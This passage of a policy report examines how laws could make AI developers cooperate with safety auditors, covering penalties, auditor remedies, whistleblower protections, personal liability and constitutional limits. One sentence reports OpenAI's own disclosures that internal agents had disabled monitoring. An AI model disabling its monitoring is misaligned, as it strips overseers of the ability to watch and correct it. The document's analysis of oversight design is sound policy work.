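On 17 March 2022 the British company P&O Ferries dismissed 786 seafarers without notice and replaced them with cheaper agency crews. British law required an employer planning 100 or more redundancies to consult the workers' unions for at least 45 days first. A week later the chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told members of Parliament that there was "absolutely no doubt" the company had to consult the unions, but that it chose not to because no union could have accepted the plan.

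The main sanction for failing to consult was compensation of up to 90 days' pay for each worker. P&O Ferries added 13 weeks' pay to its severance offers in place of consultation, and the whole package came to £36.5 million. Assuming the seafarers earned an average of £40,000 a year, about £8 million of that was in place of consultation. The company said it was losing £100 million a year. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, looked into criminal charges but decided in August 2022 not to prosecute.

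The company admitted everything, so detection was certain, and the workers received more than the statutory minimum. The law failed because the company could calculate in advance what breaking it would cost and found that cost acceptable.

Parliament has since doubled the maximum award to 180 days' pay from April 2026, through the Employment Rights Act 2025. On the same assumptions, that adds another £8 million, which might not have changed the company's decision. The Seafarers' Wages Act 2023 may be a stronger deterrent because it reduces the savings from replacing a crew with much cheaper workers. It requires operators of regular services to British ports to pay crews at least the equivalent of the national minimum wage while in British waters. An AI law could similarly reduce the gain from obstruction by barring a launch until the auditor had its documents, so that withholding them would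 cause the delay the developer was trying to avoid.

A small fine may be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers in Israel, six of which began charging parents a small fine for collecting children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to see the extra care as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers. A developer could likewise treat a $1 million fine as the price of keeping an auditor out, though a company with a legal department may think differently from parents.

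### What an auditor can do

Financial auditors can respond to obstruction without waiting for a regulator. Under ISA 705, the international auditing standard on modified opinions, an auditor whose client restricts its work must first ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the people who oversee the company and look for other ways to get the evidence. If it still can't get the evidence and the gap is material but contained, it gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the part affected. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, or state that it can give no opinion.

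When an auditor refuses to give an opinion on a listed company's accounts, the company suffers because others treat the audit as missing. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept accounts if the auditor refused an opinion because its work was limited. But in Europe, auditors withheld conclusions on the most disputed duties of several platforms, which may have suited the platforms. An AI law would have to distinguish gaps caused by the developer from questions the auditor merely found difficult or legally risky. It could treat the audit as not done in the first case, and should require the auditor to answer on the available evidence in the second.

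This approach might work in Illinois without an amendment. If a developer withheld records and the auditor therefore couldn't tell whether the developer had substantially complied, the auditor could say so in its report. The Attorney General would then have a much better argument that the developer had not obtained the required audit.

An auditor can also report obstruction to the state. Under American securities law, an auditor who finds that a listed company has probably broken the law must first tell management and the board's audit committee. If they don't deal properly with a serious violation, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the Commission by the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over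 what it reports. An AI auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement would need the same protection.

An auditor's resignation can have the fastest effect. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, writing that it could no longer rely on management's representations. The company's shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee of its board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management, so a resignation can also badly damage a company before anyone has tested the auditor's suspicions. The effect would be weaker for a developer without publicly traded shares. British law requires the departing auditor of a listed company to state its reasons, but lets the company ask a court to stop the statement from circulating if the auditor is using it to publicize defamatory material. It seems fair to give AI developers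 the same protection.

All these steps can lose the auditor a client, while the penalty for staying silent may be small. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000. He also cites an idea from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who would let a licensed private regulator penalize a developer without dropping it as a client. An auditor with that power could charge a developer a small daily fine for late documents, payable to the state, before threatening to leave. The state would have to hear appeals, since otherwise a private firm would be ruling on its own dispute.

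### Employees who talk to auditors

Employees may be the best defense against well-hidden obstruction, because they can tell an auditor about documents it doesn't know to ask for. In Illinois, whistleblower duties start in January 2027, a year before the audit duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must set up a channel for anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

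The Act forbids retaliation, but its penalty section doesn't list it among the failures that lead to a fine, and the Act gives nobody a right to sue. An engineer dismissed in retaliation would have to rely on other laws.

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why conversations with auditors need separate rules. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI blamed his dismissal on his communication with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the email for work and couldn't get the IT department to disconnect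 it.

OpenAI said that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. It is much harder to observe whether other employees now say less to METR.

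The Illinois rules would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR. The Act does not list auditors as protected recipients, and it protects only disclosures about a violation or a serious danger. It does not protect routine answers to an investigator's questions, which are where auditors learn most of what they know. A better rule would protect any truthful answer that an employee gives to an auditor under agreed security procedures. It would also require a developer that dismissed that employee within a year to give written reasons, with a copy to the regulator.

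American securities law has a sensible rule for disputes about why an employee was dismissed. An employee who reported suspected fraud has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A developer that dismissed someone over a real leak could meet that test with good records, but would struggle if it had given its reasons only orally.

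### Personal liability

Shareholders bear a company's fine, so the manager who decided to mislead the auditor may lose nothing. Personal liability exposes that manager to punishment too. In Britain, for example, misleading a company's auditor is a criminal offense. According to a summary by Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act reserves its criminal penalties for willful breaches of an emergency order. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the maximum at ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Lying to an independent verification organization would bring civil penalties, although repeating the lie to the Under Secretary might be a crime under the general federal ban on false statements to the government.

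A legislature could require a named senior officer to sign a statement that the developer gave the auditor everything it requested, except for items listed in the statement. The officer would then have a reason to ask subordinates what they had held back. The signature might fall to a head of safety with little control over other departments, so the chief executive should probably sign too. Competent people might also refuse the job, so liability should require knowingly or recklessly misleading the auditor, and should not cover a poor estimate of risk that was explained honestly.

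### Whether penalties make developers more guarded

Heavy penalties give lawyers a reason to review every answer and engineers a reason not to write things down. There is some evidence for this. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and usually without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. The self-policing American factories described earlier also responded worse when explicitly threatened, though better when closely supervised.

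Neither example settles the question for AI audits. The Danish controllers, for instance, were individuals who volunteered information about errors, not companies answering an auditor with a legal right to ask. The evidence for leniency is much stronger for people who admit problems than for people who hide them.

A law can punish concealed violations more heavily than admitted ones, but the gap between the penalties has to be wide. Suppose a developer discovers a violation that carries a $10 million fine whether or not the developer admits it. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will find the violation, the developer would pay an expected $2 million by staying silent, compared with $10 million by admitting it. Admitting the violation becomes cheaper only if the fine for an admitted violation falls below $2 million or the fine for a concealed one rises above $50 million.

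California's suit against OpenAI gives developers a recent reason to be cautious about disclosing problems. Bonta accuses the company of a lack of transparency, but he also cites its own reports that internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesman cited the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published as evidence of good faith. A state can't ignore dangerous conduct just because the company described it first. But a legislature could promise a reduced penalty for problems that a developer promptly reports and fixes, and withdraw the reduction if the developer withheld any relevant records from its auditor.

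## What legal limits does compelled engagement meet?

A developer can ask a judge to block an audit law. In the United States, it could argue that the law compels speech, allows unreasonable searches, gives public power to a private firm, takes trade secrets or conflicts with federal authority. Courts have not tested these arguments against AI safety audits. No news outlet seems to have reported a lawsuit against the Illinois Act by early December 2026, and no court seems to have ruled on whether New York City's law on hiring algorithms is constitutional.

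One reason may be that the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Another may be OpenAI's endorsement of the Act, reported in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But a trade association can sue on developers' behalf. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, brought one of the two most relevant cases.

### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

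The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. The government needs little more than a reasonable justification to make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information as part of its commercial speech. Laws that compel other kinds of speech usually have to serve a compelling interest and restrict speech no more than necessary, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass.

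In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year. The reports had to cover whether and how the companies defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. A company that omitted or misstated required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

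California called this a transparency measure about a product. The judges replied that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, were "different in character and kind". They applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting rules probably unconstitutional. They suggested that the state could have asked whether a company moderated a category without making it define the category, or perhaps required a sample of removed posts without an explanation, but they didn't decide whether either would be lawful.

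The same three Ninth Circuit judges had decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a case about another California law, less than three weeks earlier. That law required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content, among other risks, and to plan how to reduce those risks before children used the product. The judges held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled businesses to give opinions about potential harm and made them act as censors for the state.

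An AI developer could quote much of the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code against a duty to assess catastrophic risk. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, welcomed the ruling as a threat to compulsory risk assessments in privacy and AI laws generally. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) describes it more narrowly, as being about making companies evaluate whether they direct children toward harmful content. Goldman and EPIC had both filed briefs in the case.

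The narrower reading seems better, because the judges objected mainly to a state making companies judge which lawful speech was harmful. Elsewhere in the opinion, they said a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen is much closer to a question of fact than whether a post is hateful. Still, judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable involves values, and a developer would argue this. Both decisions were preliminary, and neither binds the federal courts in Illinois, which belong to a different circuit.

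### Speaking to an auditor in confidence

California argued in *NetChoice* that the risk reports would stay confidential. The Ninth Circuit answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the compelled speech. It relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision against California, which had required every registered charity to name its major donors but rarely used the names in investigations.

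Confidentiality can still help the state show that a duty is reasonable. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the Commission would see them. A developer that explains a failed test to an auditor doesn't have to endorse anything in public, and it faces less pressure to change its views. No court has decided whether a private auditor is equivalent to a regulator in this respect.

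The risk therefore depends on what the developer has to say and to whom. The assessments below are inferences from these cases.

| What the law requires | Risk of a successful speech challenge | Safer drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over existing test results and launch records | Low | Limit requests to what the audit needs |
| Answer factual questions in confidence | Fairly low | Ask what happened, who decided and what evidence they had |
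| State whether a model's risk is acceptable | Higher | Have the auditor make that judgment |
| Give reasons for rejecting a recommendation | Uncertain | Ask for technical reasons and send them only to the auditor and regulator |
| Publish the auditor's criticism | Uncertain | Have the state publish it |

The Illinois Act's publication duty may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than its access duty, because the developer has to post another party's opinion of the developer and write a summary. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that California couldn't make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. Illinois would reply that listed companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions. The developer would have little to object to if the state published the report itself.

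A duty to give reasons is harder to redesign to avoid legal challenge, because its purpose is to make the developer explain itself. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because its fourteen-day reply covers what the developer has done or intends to do. Requiring developers to explain refusals as well would make the reply more useful, but the requirement would be easier to challenge.

### Review before penalties

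NetChoice also claimed that California's law violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but the courts decided the case on free-speech grounds. The leading precedent on business records is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to keep records of their guests and show those records to the police on demand. Operators who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it.

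Under the Court's ruling, the police could inspect a hotel's register without a warrant by issuing a simple subpoena, which the hotel could then contest. An officer who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime. Businesses in closely regulated industries have less protection, but the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A state might argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but it would be unwise to draft a law that depends on winning that argument.

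The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a developer would also have to show that its auditor acted for the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them, though it upheld the tests. Illinois could fairly respond that the developer chooses the auditor and agrees on the terms. An auditor assigned by a regulator, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be more independent of the developer but would look more like an agent of the state.

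Under the U.S. House bill, the Attorney General would have to sue to collect the daily fines for denying an auditor access, so a judge would eventually review the dispute. But Section 5 is open to a challenge based on *Patel* because it gives the developer no way to contest a request before the fines start.

Lawmakers could close this gap with a fairly simple procedure. The developer would have five working days to object to a request, and an independent official would have to decide within another ten, with an appeal to a court. Penalties wouldn't accumulate during that review if the developer objected in good faith. The developer would have to preserve the disputed records and hand over everything else immediately, so that it couldn't use up the audit period with repeated objections.

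### Private auditors and public power

Congress can't hand its power to regulate an industry to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law that let producers propose prices but required a government commission to decide whether to adopt them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the company advised the Federal Communications Commission, which made the decisions.

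The auditors in the FRONTIER Act look much more like advisers than the coal producers of 1936, because officials license them and keep the power to penalize developers and suspend models. The bill protects a licensed auditor from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Injured people could therefore rarely sue the auditor, which would make supervision by officials more important.

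Illinois gives its auditors even less power, because they only write a report. A challenge under the state constitution therefore seems weak, though it too is untested.

The legal risk would grow if a private auditor could fine a developer or block a launch on its own, as some proposals would allow. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horseracing body too much enforcement power. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2025 and told the lower court to reconsider the case, so the limits are unsettled. The safest design would make an auditor's order provisional until a public official had reviewed the evidence and adopted the order.

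### Trade secrets as property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, which the government may not take without paying. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to sell them. The agency could use some of that data to consider competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee for data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit its data anyway, so using or disclosing that data under those rules was not a taking.

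A statute should therefore be fairly safe from a claim that it takes developers' property if developers know in advance who will see their secrets and the statute limits what those people may do with them. Illinois allows confidentiality terms and redactions, which should help its statute survive such a claim. Even if a developer showed that an audit had taken its property, the usual remedy would be compensation, which wouldn't necessarily stop the audit.

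States have less freedom to publish companies' information than to collect it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, because the law let the state publish the lists. xAI, the developer of Grok, raised similar property claims in December 2025 when it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. An audit law would be easier to defend if it barred auditors from using one developer's secrets in work for another and made them pay for leaks.

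### The executive order and the courts

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department's memo lists three grounds for a challenge: the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal rules override it, or it is otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds, Broadband Breakfast reports.

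The order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge to rule against one. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the statutes in which Congress barred states from regulating airline prices and most car emissions. Congress hasn't passed any rules on frontier AI audits that the Illinois Act could contradict. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress the President has "no free-standing authority" to challenge such laws.

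The interstate commerce claim also looks difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Illinois Act likewise applies to developers wherever they are based and doesn't favor local companies. A developer could still argue that the burden clearly outweighs the local benefit, but judges rarely strike down a law on that ground alone.

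The administration has joined lawsuits against other kinds of AI law. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination, claiming among other things that the required disclosures compelled speech. The Justice Department intervened with an equal-protection claim (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August, the department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that digitally undresses people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Neither law required a safety audit, so these cases mainly indicate that the administration is willing to sue.

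### Preemption by Congress

Congress could override the Illinois audit requirement by statute, which is called preemption. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The U.S. House bill expressly includes state rules requiring developers to give auditors access to models, source code or test results. Illinois could argue that its duties aren't "new" because it enacted them before the federal bill, but that defense is risky because the ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them.

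States would keep some influence. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the federal law and sue developers that broke it. States could still set rules for the AI systems they buy, so a state might refuse to buy a model whose developer hadn't passed an audit. General laws that don't target AI developers would still apply, which would probably protect California's unfair-competition claim against OpenAI.

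Trahan's November rewrite would let stricter state laws survive, but this rule could be hard to apply to audits. The Illinois audit is broader than the bill's annual audit, but the bill gives the auditor better access. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, a developer might have to meet both Illinois's broader scope and the bill's stronger access requirements. The result would be difficult to predict if they compared the two audits as a whole. The final text should say which comparison to make.

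### One national rule or several

The industry's case for a single federal rule rests partly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in estimating what an audit of a few large developers would cost.

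The argument is more persuasive when it is limited to overlapping audits. If ten states each required an audit with a different scope and timetable, the same engineers would have to answer ten sets of questions, and the few qualified auditors would repeat one another's work. Every extra audit would also expose the developer's secrets to more people. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Trump made a similar complaint when he signed the order, saying that companies couldn't function if they needed 50 approvals from 50 states.

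States reply that there is no national rule to defer to. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), the Illinois governor says that Congress and the President ought to pass similar legislation but have been unwilling. The Senate has also refused to block state AI laws without a federal replacement, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. According to Mondaq, OpenAI has written a governance framework to fit the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. This suggests that a large developer can cope with the present differences between state laws.

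Only one state currently requires a safety audit, so duplicate audits are still only a predicted problem. States could reduce duplication without action by Congress if they accepted each other's audits when the scope and access terms are at least as strong as their own.

### Proportionality and secrecy in Europe

European law has no close equivalent of the American rule against compelled speech by companies. A developer in the EU would rely mainly on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Lawmakers may limit those rights if the limit serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. The court accepted that the extra duties on such platforms interfere with the freedom to conduct a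 business, but found that the risks they pose justify the interference.

Business secrecy limits how officials and auditors handle information more than it limits their access to it. The AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply it to protect trade secrets and source code. The Digital Services Act places a similar duty on platforms' auditors, but adds that confidentiality must not adversely affect the performance of the audit. An American legislature could adopt the same provision, which would give an auditor in Illinois, for example, a much stronger argument against a ban on taking notes.
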